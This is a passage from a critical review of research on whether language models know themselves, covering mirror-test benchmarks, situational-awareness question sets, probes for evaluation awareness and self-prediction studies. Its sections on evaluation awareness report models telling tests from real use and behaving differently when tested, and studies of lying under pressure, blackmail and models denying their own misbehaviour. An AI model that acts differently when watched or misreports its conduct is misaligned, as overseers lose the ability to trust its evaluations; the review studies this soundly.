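However, this measure can be explained without self-recognition. A model is more certain about what comes next when it finds the text unsurprising, and it usually finds its own text unsurprising. G. and Lindsey found that increasing the model's internal signal of surprise raised its entropy. Low entropy may therefore be a response to familiarity, much as young infants look at their own faces differently without knowing that the faces are theirs.

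The researchers also tried something closer to the original mark test. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In the five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave "yes" a probability between 56 and 99 percent. When the researchers replaced the stored internal activity from the original request with activity from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 1 percent in four topics and to 16 percent in the fifth.

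G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares the text with what it had intended to write. If so, it uses information that a reader of the finished text lacks. But the activity they replaced also carried the request. Anyone would find an answer about haggis odder after "Think of a food" than after a request to describe haggis. An outsider who had the whole conversation might therefore reach the same verdicts, so the experiment should also compare the model with such a reader. Replacing the activity worked even after the answer was complete, and the effect didn't depend on the signal of surprise. The model's explicit report therefore relied on a different mechanism from the one behind its lower entropy.

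### A ladder made by removing hints

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye et al., 2026) is a mirror test with four levels. The model controls a hand in a simulated scene that contains a mirror and a body with a mark on it. At each step, the model receives an image and moves the hand in one of six directions. It succeeds if the hand comes close enough to the mark before the steps run out. Children and animals may fail mirror tests because they don't care about the mark, but this is much less of a problem here because the model's task is to reach it.

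The scenes are the same at every level, and only the instructions change. The last four columns show each model's average scores on four measures, each with a maximum of 1.

| Level | What the instructions reveal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | LLaVA-1.6 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror, and here is how to reason about it | .671 | .705 | .510 | −.490 |
| 1 | There is a mirror | .546 | .465 | .550 | .051 |
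| 2 | Nothing about a mirror | −.175 | .256 | −.088 | .111 |
| 3 | Nothing about a mirror, or about the mark being on one's own body | −.154 | .342 | .108 | −.512 |

Guo and colleagues' results don't support their claim that success at one level implies competence at the level below. LLaVA-1.6, a small open model, scored far better at level 2 than at level 0, where it had full guidance. Guo and colleagues attribute such cases to small models' unstable reasoning and poor instruction following, and say that stronger models' scores fall steadily as the level rises. But four of the seven commercial models, including the three in the table, scored higher at level 3 than at level 2.

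None of the 18 models reached the mark at level 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it at level 3, the top level. It did so twice, judging by the published rates, which could be luck, since even random moves occasionally reached the mark. GPT-4.1 also succeeded more often at level 1 (27 percent of scenes) than at level 0 (19 percent).

Removing a hint makes a task harder only for a model that can use the hint. Long instructions may confuse a small model, which may do better with short ones. It is also unclear whether each level tests a new ability. At level 3, for instance, a model that has discovered the mirror may need little extra help to see that the mark is on its body. Because each scene appears at all four levels, researchers could check the claimed order of the levels scene by scene instead of relying on averages.

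### How the score changes the ranking

The choice of score also decides which model looks best. The table gives results over all four levels.

| Player | Reached the mark | Steps that brought the hand closer | Final progress | Best progress | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | .870 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .968 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .155 | .593 | .389 | .630 | .442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .064 | .556 | .254 | .560 | .359 |
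| GPT-4.1 | .115 | .506 | −.011 | .469 | .270 |
| GPT-4o | .061 | .509 | .003 | .428 | .250 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | .053 | .499 | −.061 | .462 | .238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .170 | .464 | −.197 | .451 | .222 |
| Random moves | .015 | .485 | −.087 | .274 | .172 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the mark most often but ranked sixth among the models by average score, not far above random moves. The rates imply that each model made 264 attempts and that Claude succeeded only four more times than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45 to 41.

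Claude's low average comes mostly from *final progress*, which compares the hand's distance from the mark at the end with its distance at the start. The score is 1 if the hand reaches the mark, 0 if it ends as far away as it began, and −1 if it ends twice as far away. The score can fall well below −1, while the other three measures can't go below 0, so one bad attempt can cancel out several good ones. Without final progress, Claude would rank fourth.

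All of Claude's successes came at levels 0 and 1. At levels 2 and 3, its hand usually ended about twice as far from the mark as it started. Guo and colleagues observe that models often reach for the reflected body instead of the real one. A model that does this consistently will end up farther from the mark than one that moves at random, even if it locates the mark and steers well. It therefore scores lower on final progress, although it may have more of the required skills.

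### Finding one's own color

The models in *MirrorBench* are now several generations old. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones, though these are no longer current either. Each model steered a robot through a simulated room and had to go to whichever of three cubes matched its robot's color, which it couldn't see directly. The instructions told the model to use "mirror evidence", so the test doesn't show whether a model would discover a mirror unaided.

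Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90 percent of attempts with a mirror and 52 percent without one. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time on average. With only 21 attempts per condition, a guesser would match Claude's score without the mirror about one time in 18, and the best of eight guessers would match it more often. The mirror clearly helped, but Claude also named a color for itself in every attempt without a mirror.

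When the instructions falsely stated the robot's color, Claude fell from first place to last, at 14 percent, while GPT-5.1 stayed at 52 percent. The score doesn't show whether Claude misread its reflection or deferred to its instructions, as assistants are trained to do.

A low score can also hide a model's ability to recognize itself. Ministral 3 14B chose correctly in only two of 21 attempts with a mirror, but it correctly stated its color at some point in 14 of them. It completed only three attempts and got two of those right, so its main difficulty was finishing the task.

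In what Ziliotto and colleagues considered a test of robustness, distractors partly hid the reflection, and scores fell sharply. But the instructions had also changed. The model was now told to explore the room and watch the other robots, with no mention of its own color. Some models may have failed because the instructions didn't make clear that they were supposed to identify themselves.

### Robots and Rochat's levels

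Physical robots can detect a match between their own movements and an image without a language model. Oktar and colleagues describe an early robot that learned the usual delay between a motor command and seeing movement. It could then treat anything that moved with this delay as part of itself. Rochat credits newborns with a similar ability at level 1, and the robot's success supports the lean reading of the mirror test. The method would fail if another robot moved with the same delay.

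*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* reports on a wheeled robot that sent its camera and sensor readings to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers avoided terms such as "sensor" that might reveal to the model what it was. The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit" and later as a mobile indoor robot. Without the camera, it described itself as a drone. The researchers concluded that the system met Rochat's first two levels and partly met the third, identification. They saw elements of permanence in its use of memory and did not test the top level.

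This stretches Rochat's definitions. There was no mirror, and the model never had to pick itself out from other robots. It inferred what kind of machine would produce such readings, and an outsider with the same readings could make the same inference. Another language model graded the answers. Each new answer also drew on the previous one, so some of the apparent permanence may be repetition.

The study also reports that identifying itself as a robot helped the model understand its movement, but not the reverse. In Rochat's account, infants detect their own movements long before they can identify themselves. The researchers suggest that the order differs because a language model knows a great deal about robots before it controls one. That is plausible, but their evidence, a statistical model fitted to three and a half minutes of driving by one robot, can't establish which ability depends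 on the other.

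## Question batteries and awareness of being tested

Researchers can also test self-knowledge by asking a model questions about what it is and what situation it is in. Two large collections of such questions cover many abilities, so they could in principle show which develop first.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the *Situational Awareness Dataset* in 2024. It has over 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the guide to a later version. The tasks fall into seven categories:

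| Category | What a model has to do, for example |
|---|---|
| Facts | Say whether it needs three meals a day to live |
| Influence | Say whether this conversation can change how it responds in future |
| Introspection | Count the tokens in a sentence, or predict its own reply to a text |
| Stages | Say whether a text comes from training, testing or real use |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from someone else's |
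| ID-leverage | Write a poem in English if it can bake a pizza, and in Italian if it can't |
| Anti-imitation | Do something it can't do just by imitating its training text |

The maintainers of the later version ran five of the tasks on two older models. Claude 3 Haiku scored 79 percent on facts about language models in general and 60 percent on questions about itself, like the one about meals. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, scored 86 and 95 percent, doing better on the questions about itself. But only the instructions for Opus included a reminder that it was a language model. With that reminder, a model can easily infer that it doesn't need meals.

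Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* lists average scores for 24 models, but it has results for only 11 percent of the possible model-question pairs. It ranks a GPT-3.5 model second, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one version of GPT-4 last with a score of zero. The most likely reason for this ranking is that the models answered different questions, so the averages can't show how self-knowledge grows.

### AwarenessBench

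*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 questions covering 15 abilities, grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Three of the abilities reuse tasks from the Situational Awareness Dataset, so the two collections are not independent. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. More advanced models tended to do better, though none of the 18 is still current.

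Twelve engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students also answered 153 of the questions. The best model scored 66.8, almost the same as the engineers' 66.7, while the median model scored 57.9, below all three groups. The median model was furthest behind people on metacognition and self-awareness, where the lowest-scoring human group did 18.1 percent and 50.6 percent better, respectively.

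The gap in self-awareness is less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues dropped two of the four self-awareness functions as unsuitable for people. They apparently also gave every participant a perfect score for self-recognition, because people in a pilot always got it right. So the participants' own answers could affect the result on only one function.

A model can also score well on most of the functions about itself without much self-knowledge:

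| Function | Task | Another way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-monitoring | Solve a problem, then list the facts it used | Solve only easy problems, since unsolved ones don't count |
| Meta-evaluation | State its confidence in each answer | Always state its average accuracy |
| Meta-reporting | Rate itself on 18 statements about understanding minds and managing problems | Give itself high ratings |
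| Knowledge boundary | Say whether it can answer a hard question | Always say "no", if it gets most of them wrong |
| Minimal self | Answer questions about meals and the like | Repeat what it has learned about AI in general |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from a person's | Pick the text that reads more like an AI's |
| Self-image | Name its favorite flower, ten separate times | Give the same stock answer each time |

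For meta-evaluation, Li and colleagues group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A model that answers 30 percent of the questions correctly and always says it is 30 percent confident would get a perfect score, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On the knowledge-boundary task, the same model could be right 70 percent of the time by always saying that it can't answer. Li and colleagues give the random baseline for this task as 20.2 percent, but tossing a coin would be right half the time, so beating their baseline is not evidence that a model knows which questions it can answer.

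### A list or an order

The published results for the two collections don't count the models that pass a harder task while failing an easier one, so they don't show that models become able to do the tasks in a fixed order.

Li and colleagues instead correlated each function with the overall score. Thirteen of the correlations were positive, but meta-monitoring and self-image tended to get worse as the overall score rose. They conclude that current training does not improve these two abilities along with the others. The scoring could also explain the decline in meta-monitoring, because better models solve more of the difficult problems and so have to list the facts they used in more difficult cases. For self-image, the score measures only how consistent the answers are, so a model that names a different favorite flower each time scores poorly even though it may know that it has no favorite.

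The difficulty of a function also depends on how the researchers chose its questions. For the social functions, Li and colleagues removed every question that three models all answered correctly, but they did not do this for metacognition. If models score lower on a social function than on a metacognitive one, this filtering may be the reason.

Li and colleagues argue that awareness is distinct from general ability, because models with similar ratings elsewhere can differ widely on their test. Their main example is a gap of 24.2 between DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model with nearly the same rating from users' votes. All 18 models lie within 20.3 points of one another on the full test, so the 24.2 can't be a gap in points on that test. The example is also the most extreme pair they found, so it provides little evidence about how well general ability predicts the other models' scores. An ability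 scale fitted to the answers to individual questions would measure this better.

### Answers that post-training supplies

Post-training teaches a model what to say about itself, so a change in company policy may change how a new version describes itself, even if the model has no more information about itself than before.

The scores for Llama 2 at Stanford AIMS Lab fit the idea that post-training matters. Before post-training, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all averaged about 37 percent. The chat versions averaged 35, 39 and 43 percent. This might mean that larger models learn more about themselves from post-training. But the models may have answered different questions, so someone would need to repeat the comparison with the same questions.

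*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. Each model first said what creative-writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. It then responded to that prompt, described the quality of its thinking, and rated that thinking on 16 scales, including one from "automatic" to "intentional". Each model had about 40 such conversations, and another language model helped label the denials.

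Models denied having preferences in 11 percent of the opening answers and denied having experiences in 18 percent of the surveys. The differences between models were much larger. Qwen 3.5 models made these denials 82 to 95 percent of the time in both parts, while Meta's Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5 percent of its opening answers but denied having experiences in 85 percent of its surveys. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were zero and 50 percent. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.1 claims an inner life, depending on which of the two questions they used.

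DeTure concludes that companies train models to misrepresent themselves. The clustering of denials by company is good evidence that training shapes the answers, but not that the denials are false. DeTure inferred the role of training from this pattern without examining the training itself. DeTure also acknowledges that the study measures whether self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate, and that its labels can count "the question is genuinely uncertain" as a flat denial.

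Researchers could observe the effect of post-training directly by asking Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after each stage the same questions. A scale of self-knowledge should also leave out questions whose answers nobody can check. Otherwise a company could raise or lower its model's level by rewriting its guidelines.

### Adult stages in finished sentences

*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* used a test with 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken..." and "If I am asked to compromise...". It placed Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5 in the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of how people make sense of their lives. At stage 2, people think mainly of their own needs. At stage 3 they are guided by what others expect, and at stage 4 by values they have worked out for themselves. At stage 5 they can step back from those values and hold several systems of thought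 in mind at once.

The researchers had 29 models complete the sentences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each set of answers three times. Most of the recent leading models were rated at stage 4 or between stages 4 and 5, and ratings rose with release date. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model rated at stage 2. Gemini's stated reason was that GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered in single words, such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate", but the instructions explicitly allowed this.

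The rating probably measures a model's default writing style. In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer as people at stages from 2 to 5 would. Claude Opus 4.6 then identified the intended stage in all 138 sets of answers. A model that can write at any stage on request can sound like someone at stage 5 without having reached that stage.

Even with people, the test is only a rough measure. All three human raters agreed on 23 of 83 participants. The same participants also received higher ratings when a language model judged their past chats with AI instead of their completed sentences. None of the 20 sentences has a correct ending, so the test can't show whether a model has correct information about itself.

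### Evaluation awareness across model sizes

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It can serve as one level in a developmental test battery because a model that has it knows something true about its own situation.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that awareness of being tested grows with model size according to a power law, based on 15 open-weights models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built probes from 203 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggested a test and the other suggested real use. At each layer of a network, they calculated the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt and used it to rank 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

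They scored these rankings by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen text of one kind ranks above a randomly chosen text of the other. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For each model, they plotted how far the best layer's score was from .5. This favors larger models, which usually have more layers and so more chances for a layer to score well by luck. It also counts a probe that ranks the texts backward as a success. They left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and suggested that the models might have seen test material during training.

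*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same 400 texts but tested more model sizes per family and included Qwen. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the texts. The table gives the best layer's AUROC and depth, where 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end. The last column shows how often a model was right when asked whether a text came from evaluation or deployment. Chance is 50 percent.

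| Model | AUROC of best layer | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | .71 | .33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | .79 | .96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | .79 | .97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | .69 | .56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | .75 | .02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | .73 | .03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | .76 | .89 | 77% |
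| Gemma 2, 9 billion | .66 | .98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | .59 | .30 | 51% |

In Qwen, the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers. In Gemma it falls steadily, although choosing the best layer should have helped the larger models. The drop from .79 to .69 in Qwen and the decline in Gemma are too large to come from the choice of 400 texts. Manek also tested two small Llama 3.2 models, and the smaller one had the highest AUROC of any model, at .87. These results are strong evidence against one smooth curve that fits every family, though they don't rule out growth beyond 32 billion parameters.

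The best layer also moved from near the end of the network in smaller Qwen and Gemma models to much earlier in the largest ones. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between testing and real use more abstractly, making it available sooner. But in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 48 layers, a depth of .02 means the first layer. Manek took the readings at the start of each layer, before it combines information from different words, so readings from the first layer reflect only which words are in the text. The probe was therefore probably responding to vocabulary in that model rather than to recognition of a test.

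Asking the models directly gives yet another ranking. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had one of the best probes but answered no better than chance, much like children whose gaze is more accurate than their answers. In the Inspect Evals run, Claude 3 Opus scored 52 percent on the same texts, far below the tiny Gemma model. The question was worded differently, and the wording evidently matters a great deal.

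### Recognizing a test by its format

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of .71, compared with .82 for people, so the models showed no sign of privileged access. Within a family, post-training raised the AUROC by .05 to .17, while a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of only about .07.

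Much of this ability came from recognizing the format of test questions. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which some test questions looked casual and some real requests looked like test questions. On these prompts, the AUROC of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from .68 to .51. The model correctly labeled over 90 percent of the test questions that looked like tests, but it also labeled nearly all the real requests in that format as tests. A rung for evaluation awareness should therefore use prompts like these, which a model can't sort by format alone.

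Newer commercial models do better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values from .76 to .89 across 12 models, and the newest release from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. But the models were more likely to judge a transcript to be real use if Claude had written the replies, and the choice of transcripts could change which model ranked higher.

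### A threat to the other rungs

A model that recognizes a test may answer differently than it would in ordinary use, which could distort its score at any other level of the battery. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

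Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between conditions. Nayan and colleagues did find changes when they added a sentence to harmful requests. Average compliance fell from 18 to 13 percent when the sentence said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12 percent when it said that the situation was real, so the models weren't simply behaving better when they thought someone was testing them.

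Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of 15 correlations between them was reliable, so researchers can't use a single awareness score to correct a model's results on other tests. They could ask a model the same question about itself twice, once in a standard test format and once in the middle of an ordinary task. If the answers differ, the score on that part of the battery depends partly on whether the model treats the question as a test.

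## Whether models can predict their own behavior

Researchers can easily check a model's prediction about its own behavior by putting it in the situation and watching what it does. It is harder to tell whether a correct prediction came from the model's knowledge of itself, of the question, or of AI systems in general.

### Judging one's own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first measured *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it rates as 70 percent likely to be correct are right 70 percent of the time. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, larger models were better calibrated, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. They then had models answer open questions and estimate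 the probability that each answer was correct. Larger models were better at this too, and Wei and colleagues later listed this ability as emergent.

A model can judge an answer without using self-knowledge. Whether George Washington was the first US president is a fact about the world, so a model could check its own answer the same way it would check someone else's. Kadavath and colleagues note that their models couldn't even distinguish text they had written from text somebody had given them.

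Researchers have trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained only on trivia could partly tell which math and coding problems they could solve, but a model could do this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, and its predictions were a little better when it was trained on its own record of right and wrong answers instead of the other's. Because these differences were small, much of the improvement in prediction as models grow could come from knowing which questions are hard.

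### Comparing a model with an outsider

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions about its own behavior with what it actually did. For example, they asked a model to suppose that it had to continue a list of countries, and to name the second letter of the answer it would give. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. In a separate conversation, the researchers gave it the list to continue and checked whether its answer matched the prediction.

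Researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new kinds of material, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 percent to 36.6 percent, so neither model was simply the better predictor. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

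In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and changed that behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent, though they had not trained it to predict the new behavior. This is only indirect evidence of privileged access, because the experiment did not compare the model's predictions with an outsider's.

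The self-advantage did not extend to every behavior. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by starting to work out its answer internally and then reporting a property of it, such as the second letter. That would give the model information an outsider lacks, but only about the first few words of an answer.

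### The objection from similarity

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a different explanation. Suppose two people who speak different dialects each say which of two sentences sounds better. Each person's answers will fit their own speech better than the other person's, even if neither has ever paid attention to how they speak. In the same way, a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its answers will usually fit its own behavior best.

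"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, the study measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which was better. It correlated each model's answers with the probabilities of every model, including copies of Olmo 2 that differed only in their random seed. The correlations never exceeded .25, and a model's answers fit its own probabilities no better than they fit those of a near-identical copy. After accounting for similarity between models, the study found that a model's answers had no extra correlation with its own probabilities, even among the largest models. Questions about which word should come next gave the same result.

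This is a serious problem for any study that compares a model only with very different ones. But the test may be so strict that failing it doesn't rule out self-knowledge. Suppose a model's answers come entirely from its own probabilities plus random error, and the answers correlate with those probabilities at .20. If another model's probabilities correlate at .90 with the first model's, they will correlate at .20 × .90 = .18 with the first model's answers. The correlation falls in proportion to similarity, so the test would show no extra advantage for the first model, even though its answers drew only on its own probabilities. The models also had no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues' models needed to predict themselves well.

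Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without such training. Their tasks included having models predict a particular word of their own next answer, or which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models give very different answers. This makes it harder for one model to predict another, so the advantage could still be explained by a model being more similar to itself than to other models.

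### Nine tests of broader tendencies

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar asked models about tendencies that show up across many situations. Their nine behavioral evaluations included tests of knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to users who disagree, lying under pressure and blackmail. They tested six small and medium-sized models and ran three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

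In the test of giving in to users, for example, a model answered exam questions in 23 subjects, and a user then insisted that a different answer was right. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject and asked it to predict these rates. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model could therefore score well by knowing in which subjects it gave in most, even if all its predicted rates were too low. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero.

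As a *generic-subject control*, the researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model knows something specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about AI agents in general. The table gives the average correlations between these answers and the tested model's behavior.

| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation |
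|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | .16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other situations | .19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | .28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | .28 |
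| Other models, about themselves, averaged | The exact test questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | None needed | .53 |

Models predicted their own behavior better when they had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference between these two ways of asking was small enough to be chance.

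The .35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging many predictions cancels out some of their errors. It is fairer to compare one model's answers with the behavior of each model in turn. On average, a model's answers correlated at .27 with its own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior, so they described other models almost as well as they described the model itself.

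The models' answers did not fit their own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior, which suggests that the generic-subject control was not hiding real self-knowledge. It could have hidden such knowledge if models answered questions about AI in general by imagining what they would do themselves, as simulation theorists say people do when they think about others.

A lack of distinctive behavior to predict can't explain the result either. Models found the same exam subjects hard, so almost none of the reliable variation on the knowledge test was specific to one model. But nearly all of the reliable variation was model-specific in a test where the model acted as an airline's customer-service agent and customers demanded things the airline's policy forbade. That test also gives the best hint of self-knowledge. When models saw the opening of each case, their predictions correlated with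 their behavior at .11 when asked about themselves and −.09 when asked about AI agents in general. This difference is weak evidence because each model faced only seven such cases.

### Denial and ignorance

Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models working from descriptions predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. In one test of whether models would use a forbidden tool under pressure, every model predicted that it never would.

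A model that always denies misbehaving scores zero on this test, whether it is unaware of its behavior or unwilling to admit it. This test accounts for most of the gap between .24 and .28 in the table. The two questions did about equally well across the other eight evaluations. Denial can't fully explain the weak self-reports, because they were almost as weak (.06) on the knowledge test, where a model only had to say which subjects it knew best.

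Blandfort and Pawar tried to get around denial with a method from surveys about sensitive topics, in which the model reports how many items on a list it would do, but not which ones. This didn't improve the predictions. When they asked in which of two situations a model would be more likely to act, the correlation rose to .22. Comparing two situations may be easier than estimating a percentage, and it doesn't require the model to disclose a rate.

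### Why no detectable gain isn't equality

On the four evaluations where every model's behavior varied enough to compare, the frontier models' self-reports were only .02 more accurate than the smaller models' (95 percent interval from −.12 to +.17).

Before looking at the final results, Blandfort and Pawar decided to treat any advantage below .05 as negligible. They could conclude that frontier models had no meaningful advantage only if the whole interval lay below .05, but it extended to .17. The interval's width suggests that a real advantage of .10 would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in four.

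Across all 12 entries, models that knew more tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of .48). This could easily be chance, because there are so few entries and three of them are second versions of the same models. When models saw the exact questions, the correlation was only .04. Where frontier models did improve, they predicted smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, so they had probably become better at predicting AI systems in general.

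The scoring also can't credit some correct predictions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the tests of blackmail and similar acts, so a prediction of no misbehavior would have been correct. But a correlation is undefined if the measured rate is zero in every situation, so the researchers had to leave those results out.

Four models were also trained on records of their own behavior. One, Gemma 4 31B, got better at predicting how strongly it favored "yes" on different topics, with the correlation between its predictions and its behavior rising from .76 to .95. Seeing the exact questions didn't consistently improve the trained models' predictions on the nine evaluations. The training also changed the behavior the models were learning to predict, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training.

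### Explanations that help an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found better evidence of self-knowledge in models' explanations. In the test, a model makes a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then predicts what the first would decide in a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the score is 9/30, or 30 percent.

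All 18 models gave explanations that helped. To test whether this required self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations removed 30 to 36 percent of errors, depending on the family, and the replacements removed 28 to 33 percent. Models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

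That is roughly one more correct prediction in 100. Most of the benefit came from having any good explanation of the answer, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion that models mostly describe AI systems in general. Some of the rest may come from the model's written reasoning, which only it could see. But Gemma 3, which doesn't write out reasoning first, still had an advantage, though it was the smallest. Song and colleagues' objection also applies, because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons and the study didn't use a near-identical copy as a comparison.

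Explanations improved steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and trended upward in Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a fairly modest level of ability. These results measure how useful the explanations are overall, so they don't show that the self-advantage grows with size.

### Inferring self-knowledge from choices

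Models may have learned from human writing how people talk about themselves, so some researchers avoid asking for self-reports. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted animal tests in which the subject can skip a trial when unsure. In the *Delegate Game*, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can tell what it knows should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong, much as the 20-month-olds in Goupil's study asked a parent for help.

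Ackerman compared these choices with each model's results on an earlier test of the same questions. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and for some models it also controlled for their estimates of how many people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlations never exceeded .3. The correlations were higher in newer models on three of the four sets of questions, and the trend on the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance.

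A model's choice to answer or defer to a teammate can be biased. OpenAI's models often chose to answer even when the teammate was better, which would hide some of their knowledge of their own limits. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat its better member, and only on two sets of questions.

The *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and that it must choose a different one, but it isn't shown the earlier answer. In a comparison condition, it is told only that its answer was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, though at best about half as often as they would have with perfect self-knowledge.

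They could also have done this by choosing at random or picking an implausible option. Ackerman could rule out these alternatives on both sets of multiple-choice questions for only three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1. Since GPT-4o Mini is a small model and more capable ones did less well, OpenAI's post-training may matter more than size here. These games are good evidence that models use some information about their own confidence and likely answers, but weaker evidence of privileged access, because no other model tried to predict which questions the player would miss.

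### A test that found no privileged access

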